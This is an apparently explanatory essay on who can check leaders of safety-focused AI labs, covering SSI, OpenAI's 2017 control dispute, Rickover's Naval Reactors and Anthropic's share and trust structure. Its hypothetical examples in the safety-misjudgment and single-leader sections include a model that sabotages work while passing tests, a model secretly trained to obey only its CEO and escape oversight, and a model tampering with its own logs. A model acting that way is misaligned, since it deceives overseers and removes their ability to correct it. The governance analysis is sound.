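# Checks on leaders who control both research and strategy in safety-focused AI labs

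## The roles involved and how labs combine them

Several of the companies building the most capable AI models gave safety as a reason for starting. The founders of OpenAI (2015), Anthropic (2021) and Safe Superintelligence (2024) all held that AI more capable than people could do enormous harm, so it mattered who built it and how. At some of these labs, one person chooses the research direction, runs the business and has the last word on whether a model is safe enough. Even a leader who is honest, careful and very good at the science can be wrong about safety. Whether anyone would catch the mistake depends on who else can see it and has the authority to act, which depends on how the lab has divided a few jobs.

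### What each role decides

A company's board of directors hires the chief executive, can dismiss them, and approves the largest commitments, such as a merger or a big sale of shares, but it does not run the company from day to day. Shareholders usually elect the board, though some AI labs also give a nonprofit or a trust a say. Many directors have other jobs, meet a few times a year, and know little about a new model beyond what the managers have told them. An independent director is one who has no job at the company and no close financial or family tie to its managers.

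The chief executive runs the company, which includes hiring, spending, raising money, and deciding what to sell and when. The board chair sets the board's agenda, leads its meetings and often leads its review of the chief executive. Sometimes one person holds both roles, an arrangement known as CEO duality.

A chief scientist decides what the lab tries to discover, which methods it pursues and which experiments get scarce computing power. The title carries no particular powers under company law. A chief scientist's influence comes from the chief executive's trust and from the researchers, who may leave if the chief scientist does.

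Combined leadership means that one person sets both a lab's research direction and its company strategy. It differs from CEO duality, in which the CEO also chairs the board, and a lab can have either without the other. CEO duality makes the board less independent of the person it supervises, while combined leadership removes a source of disagreement below the board. When two people hold the jobs, a scientist who distrusts a training method has to persuade an executive who wants to launch, and a director who hears about the dispute learns that there is something to ask about. When one person holds both jobs, that person weighs the concerns privately, and the board may hear only the decision.

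The release decision matters most here. It covers whether to train a given model further, use it inside the company or make it public. Labs can make these choices separately, months apart. OpenAI first limited its GPT-5.6 model to "trusted partners" while assessments of its capabilities continued, then launched it publicly on July 9, 2026. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the US government had asked for the limit. Internal use is included because a model can do damage on a lab's own computers before any customer uses it.

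Unless a company has a rule saying otherwise, the chief executive or someone the chief executive picks makes the release decision. OpenAI's founders considered such a rule before they had announced the organization. In a November 2015 email that OpenAI (2024) published, Sam Altman told Elon Musk that the bylaws would require board consent to release "any technology that potentially compromises the safety of humanity", and that the researchers' employment contracts would refer to the rule. The idea is strong, but somebody has to decide that a technology is potentially dangerous before the board gets its vote, and a leader who sincerely thinks a model is harmless has no reason to send it to the board. The proposal also covered only release, not training or internal use.

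### Safety misjudgment

A safety misjudgment is a sincere but wrong belief that a model, training method or plan is safe enough to go ahead. Suppose a lab's chief executive approves the release of a model that will sabotage some kinds of work. This is a safety misjudgment if the chief executive read the test results and believed that training had removed the tendency, but the tests were too easy to reveal it. It is fraud if the tests did reveal it and the chief executive told the board that the model had passed. It is recklessness if the chief executive suspected a problem, knew that nobody had run the tests and launched anyway because a rival was about to. It is a bid for power if the chief executive had the model secretly trained to obey only the chief executive, so that no board or government could take back control.

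Fraud and misjudgment require different checks. An auditor can expose fraud by comparing what the leader told the board with the lab's records. The same comparison won't reveal an honest misjudgment, because the leader reported what they believed and the records agree. To catch a misjudgment, someone has to examine the underlying evidence, reach a different conclusion and have enough standing for their disagreement to affect decisions.

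OpenAI's published emails contain two examples of the kind of belief at issue. In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's leading scientist, told Musk and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, that the team would "completely solve the problem of adversarial examples by the end of August". Adversarial examples are inputs, such as slightly altered images, that fool a neural network into a wrong answer, and researchers were still breaking proposed defenses years later. In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that OpenAI was the only AI lab on course to solve safety within three years, at least in outline. Nothing suggests that either man was bluffing, but neither email shows that a release depended on the forecast, so these are not full cases of safety misjudgment.

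Sutskever spent most of his email arguing that progress in AI would depend on far larger computers and that OpenAI had to spend accordingly. He was broadly right about that, and early. His wrong forecast about adversarial examples came a few paragraphs later. One email is an anecdote, but it shows how a leader can earn deference on one kind of question and then make an error on another.

### Safe Superintelligence

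Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is the clearest current case of combined leadership. Sutskever had been OpenAI's chief scientist and took part in the board's brief removal of Altman, its chief executive, in November 2023. He launched SSI in June 2024 with Daniel Levy, an OpenAI colleague, and Daniel Gross, a former AI executive at Apple (Hetzner, 2024). For its first year, SSI divided the roles conventionally, with Gross as chief executive and Sutskever as the scientist who had attracted people to the company.

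That ended in July 2025, when Gross left to join Meta's new superintelligence group. Sutskever announced that he was becoming CEO and Levy president (Hemmadi, 2025). Meta had reportedly tried to buy SSI first. Sutskever thus came to hold both roles when a co-founder left, and SSI gave no public argument that one person should hold both. Levy may well be a real check on him. A joint announcement by NVIDIA and SSI a year later (NVIDIA, 2026) names both men as SSI's leaders but leaves open how they divide decisions.

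Safe Superintelligence (SSI)'s public position on safety is a few sentences long. On its website, as of August 2025, the company promises to make its systems more capable as quickly as it can while ensuring that safety "always remains ahead". It adds that its business model insulates safety from short-term commercial pressure. The site has no written safety policy. It specifies no test that a model must pass and no threshold for stopping, and it names nobody responsible for declaring that safety has fallen behind. It also doesn't list SSI's directors. Neither the website nor the 2026 announcement explains how the founders and investors divide the votes, or whether anyone could dismiss Sutskever. SSI may have good answers in private, but outsiders cannot tell.

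SSI's funding is better known. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reports that the company had raised more than $7 billion, was valued at $32 billion in PitchBook data, and had released no notable models or papers. Its backers include Alphabet, Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia Capital and, since July 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia. Nvidia has not disclosed the size of its stake, but *Nvidia Pours Billions Into Safe Superintelligence* cites reports from Reuters and Bloomberg, based on unnamed sources, of about $5 billion.

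SSI plans to use Nvidia's chips to increase its computing power tenfold within twelve months. "We have research that is worthy of scaling up," Sutskever said in the announcement. Nvidia committed itself after getting what the two companies called rare access to SSI's "closely guarded" research, so at least one outside party has looked at it. But Nvidia stands to gain from a decision to scale up, because it sells the chips and now owns part of SSI, so its approval is weak evidence that scaling up is safe.

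SSI may also be changing its plan. According to OODA Loop, Sutskever told Bloomberg at the launch that the company's first product would be safe superintelligence and that it "will not do anything else" until then. In August 2026 Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that one investor, Gavin Baker of the Atreides fund, expected a first language model within days, and that other investors were pressing for signs of a product. Much of that article is rumor, and no launch seems to have followed. If SSI releases a model early, Sutskever will be judging his own research, his company's need for a product and the model's safety.

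### The 2017 dispute at OpenAI

Sutskever has himself argued strongly against concentrated control. By mid-2017 OpenAI, then a nonprofit, had concluded that it needed billions of dollars for computing power. Its leaders began negotiating with Musk, their co-chair and a major donor, over forming a for-profit company. Musk wanted to be chief executive and hold a majority of the equity. Shivon Zilis, who acted as go-between, wrote to Brockman that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" on a share between 50 and 60 percent.

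In mid-September Musk outlined a board on which he could appoint four directors and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would hold three seats. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company" but that this would change quickly as the board grew to twelve or, more probably, sixteen members, leaving him with a quarter of the votes. If everyone else on such a board opposed the four of them, he added, "we should probably lose".

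Under Musk's outline, adding a director would have needed the consent of all but one of the existing directors. On a board of seven that means six votes, so any two directors could have blocked an addition. Musk's four appointees could therefore have kept the board at seven, and his majority intact, indefinitely. He may not have intended this, and he said he would not expect to fill his four seats at once, but the outline left it to him whether his control would be diluted.

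On September 20 Sutskever sent Musk and Altman a letter on behalf of himself and Brockman. He wrote that the proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI" (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across the full range of intellectual work). Musk had said he did not want such control, but Sutskever wrote that Musk's conduct in the negotiation suggested otherwise, and that he might keep control later "despite current intent to the contrary". Musk had also argued that the others could always leave. Sutskever and Brockman replied that once the company was really on course for AGI, it would matter more than any individual, so threatening to leave would have little effect. They thought it "a bad idea to create a structure where you could become a dictator", especially when other structures were available.

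The two wrote that they had not been able to fully trust Altman's judgment during the process and did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. But they credited him with being a "genuine counterbalance" to Musk and said they were much worse at it.

They admitted that they had kept quiet because they feared damaging the relationship and losing their partners, and because they had let the prospect of financial return in two or three years drive their decisions. Both were senior, understood the technology, had a say in the decision and saw the problem, yet they nearly signed anyway. The letter went out the day after they had been considering their final commitment.

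Musk answered within minutes: "Guys, I've had enough." He said the discussions were over and that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to staying. Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit. Musk left the board in February 2018.

OpenAI selected and published these emails while defending itself against a lawsuit by Musk. The September 20 letter can be checked against another source, because Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces it from a court exhibit in essentially the same words. The dispute was more about power than about safety misjudgment, but the letter's central argument also applies to safety misjudgment. The objection was to what the structure would permit, whatever the person in control intended, and a structure that nobody can correct is as dangerous under an honest but mistaken leader as under an ambitious one.

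### Who holds the roles in late 2026

In the table, a year in brackets marks the date of an appointment or title that may have changed since. A dash marks a post with no confirmed holder.

| Lab | Chief executive or equivalent | Chief scientist or equivalent | Chair and board |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSI | Ilya Sutskever | Ilya Sutskever, in practice | Not listed on its website |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | Jared Kaplan (2025) | Seven directors in May 2026; chair — |
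| OpenAI | Sam Altman | Jakub Pachocki (2024) | Bret Taylor, chair (2023) |
| Google DeepMind | Koray Kavukcuoglu, senior vice president | Demis Hassabis, for all of Alphabet | Hassabis chairs the unit; Alphabet's board governs the company |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Mira Murati (2025) | John Schulman (2025) | — |

Altman and Brockman still speak publicly for OpenAI on how far AI development should go. On November 30, 2026, they called for AI labs to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards in place before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Like SSI, Thinking Machines, which Murati founded after leaving her job as OpenAI's technology chief, has NVIDIA as both an investor and its supplier of computing power.

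Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also came from research, which he led at OpenAI. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, lists him as chief executive and his sister Daniela Amodei as president. Both sit on the board, whose other five members The Information listed in May as Yasmin Razavi, Jay Kreps, Reed Hastings, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell. The company is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body without a financial stake, has appointed a majority of the directors, according to Anthropic. However, Mowshowitz's interpretation in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) is that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

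The most recent leadership change was at Google DeepMind, where co-founder Hassabis stepped down as chief executive on August 5, 2026. Kavukcuoglu now oversees Gemini model development, frontier research and the Gemini app, and reports to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, according to the staff messages from Pichai and Hassabis in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. He does not have a stand-alone chief executive title (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). He too leads both research and product, but Pichai can overrule him. Jeff Dean, the unit's chief scientist, left at the same time to start a company (Axios, 2026, *Google's AI leadership shuffle*).

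Hassabis's new title of chair could mislead, because the chair of a unit inside a larger company does not lead a board that can dismiss the unit's head. His own message describes his role in the unit as advising Kavukcuoglu and the other leaders. His old title may also have misled people in July about who made the daily decisions. Peers argued in *What Google’s AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession* that the change meant little because Kavukcuoglu had already been running DeepMind from day to day, and Hassabis told staff much the same about the Gemini models.

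## The case for leaving authority with a technical founder

Sutskever has published no defense of holding both jobs at SSI, but there is material for one in SSI's launch statement, what Anthropic tells investors about its founders, a branch of management theory, and the career of an American admiral who ran the Navy's reactor program for three decades. People who favor leaving authority with a technical founder accept that leaders make mistakes, but they think a lab will make more of them if the final word goes to people who know less about the technology or who answer to shareholders.

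### Knowledge of the hazard

When Safe Superintelligence launched, Sutskever said that "we mean safe like nuclear safety", as quoted in GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?*. He was contrasting this with the content moderation that internet companies call trust and safety. The company's founders describe safety and capabilities as "technical problems to be solved" in tandem. They don't say who should decide when a model is safe, but if safety is mainly a research problem, the best researcher is a natural choice.

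Suppose a model refuses to help with sabotage in 99 of 100 trials. A director would find that result reassuring. The person who planned the training may know that the training data included near-copies of the test, which makes the result very weak evidence that the model is safe. The board can hire experts, but it has to suspect a problem before it knows what to ask them, and much of what a researcher knows about a model never reaches a briefing paper.

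Supporters can also point to the OpenAI board's dismissal of Altman in 2023, though this evidence is weaker than it looks. A paper covered by Fortune (2026) argues that the directors appointed to guard the company's mission undermined it, because Altman stayed while the board members who cared about safety left, as did leading researchers who shared their concern. But Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that an independent review found the dismissal was prompted by a breakdown in trust rather than concern about AI safety. The board also had technical knowledge, since Sutskever sat on it and joined in the removal before publicly regretting it. The directors' failure to make the dismissal last is little evidence of how well they could judge a model.

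### One person who can stop the work

Admiral Hyman Rickover, who led the US Navy's nuclear propulsion program until 1982, held that responsibility "can only reside and inhere in a single individual". When several people share a decision, each can assume that another has checked. A chief scientist may assume that the chief executive will weigh the dangers of a launch, while the chief executive assumes that the scientist would have objected if there were any. The board hears no complaint and assumes that both have looked. In this way, the whole question can go unexamined even when everyone is honest and hardworking.

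A single leader can also act fast. If a training run shows signs that a model is tampering with its own logs, someone who controls both research and the business can halt it within minutes, whatever the commercial cost, while a committee would first need papers and a quorum. SSI's founders promise "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles", which is partly a claim about speed. OpenAI also gives one person the decision to release a model, though its chief executive is not its lead scientist. According to Stokel-Walker, an internal group recommends safeguards, and the chief executive or a designate then decides whether the model is safe enough to release, subject to a separate committee that can halt it.

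Speed and accountability are good reasons to let the leader stop a project, but much weaker reasons to let the leader continue one alone. If a lab let any of three people halt a run but required all three to agree before resuming it, it would stop at least as fast as a lab with one decision-maker. Speed also doesn't help when the leader wrongly believes the model is safe, because the leader won't want to stop. Accountability requires someone who can dismiss or overrule the leader. Otherwise, everyone will know whom to blame after a disaster, but it will be too late to prevent it.

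### Founder votes as a shield for safety spending

Founder control means founders hold enough votes to decide most shareholder questions, whatever share of the company they own. The argument for it at a safety-focused lab is that investors will want too little safety work, because it costs money now and its benefits are hard to measure. Anthropic makes this case to its investors. It has given its seven co-founders 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote, describing them as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to a Reuters story reproduced in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026). The company warns that the founders' decisions may conflict with shareholders' financial interests, even in the long term.

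Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, illustrates the danger with Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), he says Musk's offer was so high that the directors' duty to shareholders would have obliged them to accept it, even if they had thought him the wrong person to police public debate. Directors of a public benefit corporation may consider more than shareholders' financial interests. Founders' voting control adds further protection, since outside investors cannot assemble a majority to punish the founders for rejecting such an offer.

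OpenAI's history supplies some support. Hetzner (2024) reports in *Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI after mutinying against Sam Altman* that Jan Leike, who led a safety team there with Sutskever, resigned in 2024 and accused the company of breaking a promise to give the team 20 percent of its computing power. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, saw the wider dispute as one between people interested in safety, like Sutskever, and people interested in profits, like Altman. If that's right, a founder who cared more about safety would have spent more on it. But management controlled the team's computing budget, not shareholders, so the example supports choosing the right leader more than giving a leader extra votes.

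Anthropic's own examples have a similar problem. The company tells investors that it chose not to build image and video generators, which would have sold well, to save computing power for research and safety. It also restricted access to Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability. Both choices probably cost it revenue. But the founders' special share cannot have made them possible, because Anthropic made both choices before the share existed and planned to issue it just before the public offering in November 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) offers a better test, which is whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target.

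Voting control also protects the founders only from pressure by shareholders. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion in hand, so the founders still have to get the other $670 billion or so from customers, lenders and new investors. Voting control doesn't protect a lab from competitors either. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI, and that it will not slow development on its own.

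Investors sometimes push for more safety. In August 2026 Meta, which Mark Zuckerberg controls through shares with extra votes, agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. Shareholder activists had raised the issue at its annual meetings for years, and Meta had pushed back. Founder control lets a founder resist investors whether they push for safety or against it, so whether it protects safety depends on the founder.

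### Stewardship theory

The word "stewards" in Anthropic's filing matches an older academic argument. Most research on corporate boards starts from agency theory, which treats a manager as an agent whose interests differ from the owners'. Left alone, the agent will take too much pay, avoid effort or build an empire, so the owners must monitor the agent and offer incentives. Lex Donaldson and James Davis (1991), in *Stewardship Theory or Agency Theory*, instead assume that a manager "essentially wants to do a good job" and cares about achievement, responsibility and the organization's success. If the company does badly, its structure probably got in the manager's way.

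Donaldson and Davis therefore recommend clear, unified authority. In particular, they defend having the CEO also chair the board, because subordinates and directors then know who leads. They did not write about combined leadership in a research lab, but their reasoning easily extends to it. Splitting research from strategy gives a committed founder another person to persuade, and constant policing may teach the founder to focus on managing the overseers instead of working on the problem.

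*Toward a Stewardship Theory of Management* (1997), by James Davis, David Schoorman and Lex Donaldson, sets out the risk of trusting a manager, who may act as a steward or as a self-interested agent. Owners and manager together do best when the owners trust a steward. Policing a steward wastes money and causes frustration, and may make the steward self-interested. Owners do worst when they trust a manager who is already self-interested. Their choice depends on how likely each kind of manager is and how much damage a betrayal would do. Owners may accept a few betrayals in exchange for many well-run companies if the most they can lose is a bad year's profit, but even a small chance of having picked the wrong manager matters a great deal if the loss could be irreversible.

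Agency theory and stewardship theory are hard to apply here because they disagree about managers' motives, and even a perfect steward can misjudge safety by misreading a test. Trust may help if a founder who feels trusted shares doubts more freely with the board, but someone on the board must be able to use what the founder shares.

### Rickover and the nuclear Navy

Rickover's naval reactor program is probably the best historical case for concentrated technical authority over a dangerous machine. In 1948 the Navy put him in charge of its nuclear power branch. Soon afterward the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that then controlled American reactors, also put him in charge of its naval reactors branch, so in effect he could request something as a naval officer and approve it as a civilian official. He directed the laboratories that designed the reactors, set standards for the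 shipyards, and personally interviewed thousands of officers who wanted to serve on nuclear ships. Captains wrote to him directly about the condition of their reactors. His former deputy Theodore Rockwell recalls in *The Rickover Effect* (1992) that staff sent him carbon copies of the letters they drafted.

Rickover used this authority both to stop work and to push on. Richard Hewlett and Francis Duncan describe an example of each in *Nuclear Navy* (1974). In 1954 a small steam pipe burst aboard *Nautilus*, the first nuclear submarine, while it lay at the dock. The shipyard had installed the wrong kind of pipe, and nobody could be sure where else it had been used, so Rickover had all the suspect pipe torn out, which was expensive but plainly right. The year before, at a prototype reactor on land in Idaho, he had extended a full-power test to simulate an Atlantic crossing. When equipment began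 to give trouble, engineers advised him to end the run, but he refused and the reactor finished it safely. If it had failed, people would now cite his refusal as a warning about leaders who don't listen.

By the program's own count, US naval reactors have operated for more than 7,000 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year counts as one) without a reactor accident or a release of radioactivity that harmed people or the environment. Other reactor programs had fatal accidents. In 1961, an Army reactor in Idaho exploded and killed its three operators, and a cooling failure on the Soviet submarine K-19 fatally irradiated several of its crew. Most of the US Navy's reactor-years came after Rickover retired, however, so the organization deserves as much credit for the record as he does.

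It also covers reactors, which are only one part of a submarine. The USS *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard. The Navy's inquiry thought that a seawater pipe had probably failed. The reactor appears to have shut down as designed, which left the crew without the power to drive the boat back up. Rickover's organization later changed its procedures so that crews could restore propulsion sooner. Investigators still disagree about the sequence of events, but if this account is right, a rule that protected the reactor made the ship less safe, and Rickover, the country's leading expert on naval reactors, had not foreseen this.

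Rickover also had less freedom than his reputation suggests. The Atomic Energy Commission's outside safety committee reviewed his designs, and Congress funded the program and questioned him at length. Congress also protected him. Navy selection boards twice passed him over for promotion, which would normally have ended his career, but senators intervened and he became an admiral in 1953. This support protected him roughly as founder votes protect a founder, except that Congress could withdraw it. After the normal retirement age, he served on two-year extensions. In November 1981 the Navy's civilian secretary, John Lehman, declined to give him another, and he retired at the end of January 1982.

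Rickover also did not command the ships. Fleet commanders decided where a submarine went and answered for its mission, and they had their own boards to examine reactor crews. But they could not relax Rickover's reactor rules, even if they badly wanted a submarine at sea. At an AI lab, his nearest equivalent would be a chief scientist who also sets binding safety standards, while someone else answers for products and revenue. Sutskever's position at SSI is closer to the one Rickover would have held if he had also commanded the fleet.

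The board that investigated the 2003 loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* drew much the same lesson from Naval Reactors. It held the program up as a model for NASA, praised its insistence on hearing minority opinions, and recommended a technical authority independent of the managers responsible for the shuttle's schedule. The separation at Naval Reactors wasn't perfect. Rickover campaigned for more nuclear ships, so he had a stake in people believing that reactors were safe, and he judged designs that his own laboratories had produced. His case supports giving one expert authority over both the research direction and the technical safety standards, but it doesn't support giving that expert authority over company strategy too.

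It was also easier to be an expert in reactors than it is in AI. Rickover could run a full-size prototype in the desert before sending a reactor to sea, and a burst pipe is obvious. An AI lab has no comparably reliable test of whether a model will behave well once it is more capable than its examiners.

### The leader's judgment, motives and successor

This view assumes that a founder who is good at making models more capable is also good at judging whether they are safe. Sutskever's 2017 emails give a small reason to doubt this, since he was right about computing power but wrong about adversarial examples. The view also assumes that the founder will keep hearing bad news from people whose careers depend on the founder's good opinion. Rickover's pink copies solved part of that problem, but they required an enormous amount of reading.

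Anthropic's founders can answer doubts about their motives better than most. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares in the company, and their special voting share pays them nothing. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, which works out at roughly 1.4 percent of the company. At the expected valuation of $1.5 trillion, a founder who kept a fifth of those shares would still have about $4 billion. But money may not be the main worry. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that people inside the Silicon Valley bubble "really think that what they're doing is for the good of humanity". That sincerity makes fraud less likely, but it may make misjudgments about safety more likely.

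A founder's votes and offices can also pass to a successor who may lack the founder's knowledge and commitment. Anthropic addresses this by spreading the votes among seven people and letting them lapse. The special share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg, although the Reuters account refers to "co-founders or their successors", which could delay that. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, so that no buyer can replace them all at once. The Long-Term Benefit Trust will still choose most of them.

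The plan is a sensible way to keep the company's purpose, but it gives less support to the argument from knowledge, because it passes power from people who built the models to trustees whose backgrounds include global health, central banking, national security and physics. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If such people can be relied on to oversee the company after the founders leave, it is hard to see why they could not overrule a founder now.

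The Navy tried to preserve the expertise. The day after Rickover retired, President Reagan signed an order on how the program would be led. It required the director to have a technical background in naval nuclear propulsion, set an eight-year term, and guaranteed access to the secretaries of energy and the Navy. Congress made these terms law in 1984. Rickover's successors inherited most of his authority but not his open-ended tenure. SSI has announced no succession plan. If Sutskever left, Levy, as president, would be the obvious candidate to replace him, and investors who backed SSI for Sutskever's judgment would be relying on someone else's.

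## The case for a board that can overrule the chief executive

People who want a strong board think a plan should need approval from someone other than the person who proposed it, because that person has already concluded that it is good. They can hold this view without believing that the directors know more about AI than the founder does. Anthropic and OpenAI have each tried to build such a board, and Delaware courts have ruled on how closely directors must monitor a company's most serious risks.

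### Separating the proposal from the approval

Eugene Fama and Michael Jensen gave the standard argument in *Separation of Ownership and Control* (1983), a founding paper of agency theory. They divided a decision into four steps. Someone proposes a course of action, someone approves it, someone carries it out, and someone measures the results and rewards or punishes the people responsible. They called proposing and carrying out "decision management", and approving and measuring "decision control".

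Fama and Jensen argued that when managers don't bear most of the cost of their own mistakes, the organizations that survive tend to give management and control to different people. A ruinous merger costs the chief executive a job but wipes out the shareholders' savings, so the shareholders want somebody else to approve it. Fama and Jensen saw the same pattern in charities, mutual insurers and large partnerships. In a corporation, the board is the highest level of control. They expected it to include senior managers, who know the business best, and outside directors, who would settle disagreements among the managers. When one person leads both research and strategy, fewer of these disagreements reach the outside directors.

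Fama and Jensen allowed an exception for small organizations in which one or two people hold most of the important knowledge. It can be efficient for those people to both propose and approve decisions, provided that they also own the business and so bear the losses from their own errors. SSI is somewhat similar, since it is small and built around one scientist. But it runs on outside investors' money, and if it released a dangerous model, most of the harm would fall on people who own no part of it. That would be true even if Sutskever owned every share. Fama and Jensen were writing about money, not disasters, but their reason for the exception plainly doesn't hold for SSI.

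Agency theorists mostly worry about selfish managers, but their remedy of separate approval can also catch honest mistakes, because a leader who needs approval has to show the evidence to someone who isn't yet committed. Suppose a chief executive wants to release a model because it behaved well in all 200 of its safety tests. If the model misbehaves once in every 500 uses, there is about a two-in-three chance that 200 tests would reveal nothing. A director with a statistician's help could point this out without knowing how the lab trained the model. The same director would probably miss a subtler flaw, such as test questions that had leaked into the training data. Fama and Jensen stressed that specialist knowledge is hard to pass on, so separate approval works best on errors that an outsider can see in the documents submitted for approval.

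### Anthropic's five kinds of stock

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 with a structure meant to keep outside investors from controlling the company while leaving the board partly independent of the founders. Anthropic and Lichtenberg describe five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other ordinary shareholders | 49.9 percent of the general vote, however many shares exist | Yes |
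| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1 percent of the general vote | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires one | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |

The general vote covers most shareholder decisions, but it fills only three of the seven board seats. The trust fills the other four, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), which draws on the final prospectus. The founders' share of the vote is enough to decide the three seats but gives them no say over the trust's four. Public shareholders therefore can't elect anyone against the founders' wishes, and Anthropic warns them that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a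 vote.

This differs greatly from Meta, where Zuckerberg's extra votes elect the whole board. If Anthropic's four trust-elected directors concluded that Dario Amodei was wrong about a model, they could outvote the other three and stop the release. They could also dismiss him as chief executive despite the founders' 50.1 percent. The founders could still use that share to defeat a merger or any other proposal that needed the general vote.

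The founders can vote the share as they like only if a majority of them agree. Otherwise, it votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares. For example, if 60 percent of Class A votes favor a proposal, the founders' share also splits 60 to 40, and the proposal gets 60 percent of the total. Dario and Daniela Amodei would need at least two of the other five founders to control the share. Dario would have some extra influence in a deadlock because he votes shares belonging to two charities, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

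The founders' share will lapse after most of them have left, but the trust's share does not expire. KSL reports that Anthropic has also planned for the trust's share passing to someone who isn't bound by the company's mission. The directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, but this protection is weaker because the new holder could choose directors with their own ideas about what benefits the public.

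Amazon and Google have no general votes, but business partners can pressure a company in other ways. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. A board that delays an important model might therefore also delay money the company was counting on. Zinner finds similar rights in several suppliers' contracts, but no evidence that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. The listing has made such pressure easier to resist. Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from the share sales, against $70.7 billion of commitments due in the year from September 30, so its board could probably afford to hold a model back for a few months.

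### The seats behind the majority

A trust that appoints four of a board's seven directors loses its majority if one of those four seats is empty. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust began in 2023 with the power to elect a gradually increasing number of directors (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, dates its majority to April 14, 2026, when Anthropic announced the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Jay Kreps, another of the trust's directors, resigned the following month. His seat was still empty in early October, according to the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The trust lost its majority after a few weeks, and its appointees then held three of the six filled seats for at least four months.

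In those months an even split on the board would have favored Dario Amodei. As loops explains, the charter then in force let the chief executive break ties if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. He presumably could not have used that vote to save his own job. But a disagreement about whether a model was safe would not obviously count as a conflict, even though he would be judging his own company's work. If he, his sister and Yasmin Razavi, the investors' director, had voted to go ahead, the trust's three directors could not have stopped them.

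Anthropic adopted a new charter for the listing, so the tie-breaking vote may not have survived. Seven voting directors cannot tie, but a tie becomes possible when a seat is vacant or a director has to sit out a vote. The chief executive then has an advantage even without a tie-breaking vote, because a tied motion normally fails. If the chief executive has already approved a release and the directors split evenly on a motion to halt it, the release goes ahead. If the most dangerous models needed the board's approval before release, a tie would stop the release instead.

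Zinner notes that filling one of the trust's four seats requires additional approval. If the founders or the existing board control that approval, the trust can freely choose only three directors, one short of a majority. A director who needed the founders' approval might still vote against them later, but the founders could keep out anyone they expected to be difficult.

Anthropic does not have CEO duality, since Daniela Amodei chairs the board. But as the company's president and the chief executive's sister, she fails both parts of the test for an independent director. She may criticize her brother frankly in private, but a director who wanted the board to discuss his judgment would have to raise it with her or with Reed Hastings, the Netflix co-founder, who is lead independent director. That post exists largely to give directors someone to turn to who is not a company executive, and the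 trust appointed Hastings to the board.

Daniela Amodei also sits on the committee that handles board nominations. KSL reports that Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to do that work but exempts companies that a single holder controls, and Anthropic qualifies because of the trust. The trust's control is meant to make the board more independent, but it has also allowed the company to put an executive on the nominating committee.

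The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both hold trust seats, and neither works for Anthropic. Narasimhan runs a company that must satisfy regulators that its drugs are safe, so he will recognize a weak trial. But neither he nor Liddell is an AI researcher, and their other commitments limit how much they can read, so they will depend on whoever chooses which test results to send them.

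### The trustees

The trustees have less direct control, because they choose the directors who vote on a model but never vote on one themselves. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as able to stop company decisions. The trustees can do this by replacing directors until four are willing to vote no, but the process is slower than that description suggests. Once elected, directors owe their legal duties to the company and its shareholders, and need not do what the trustees want.

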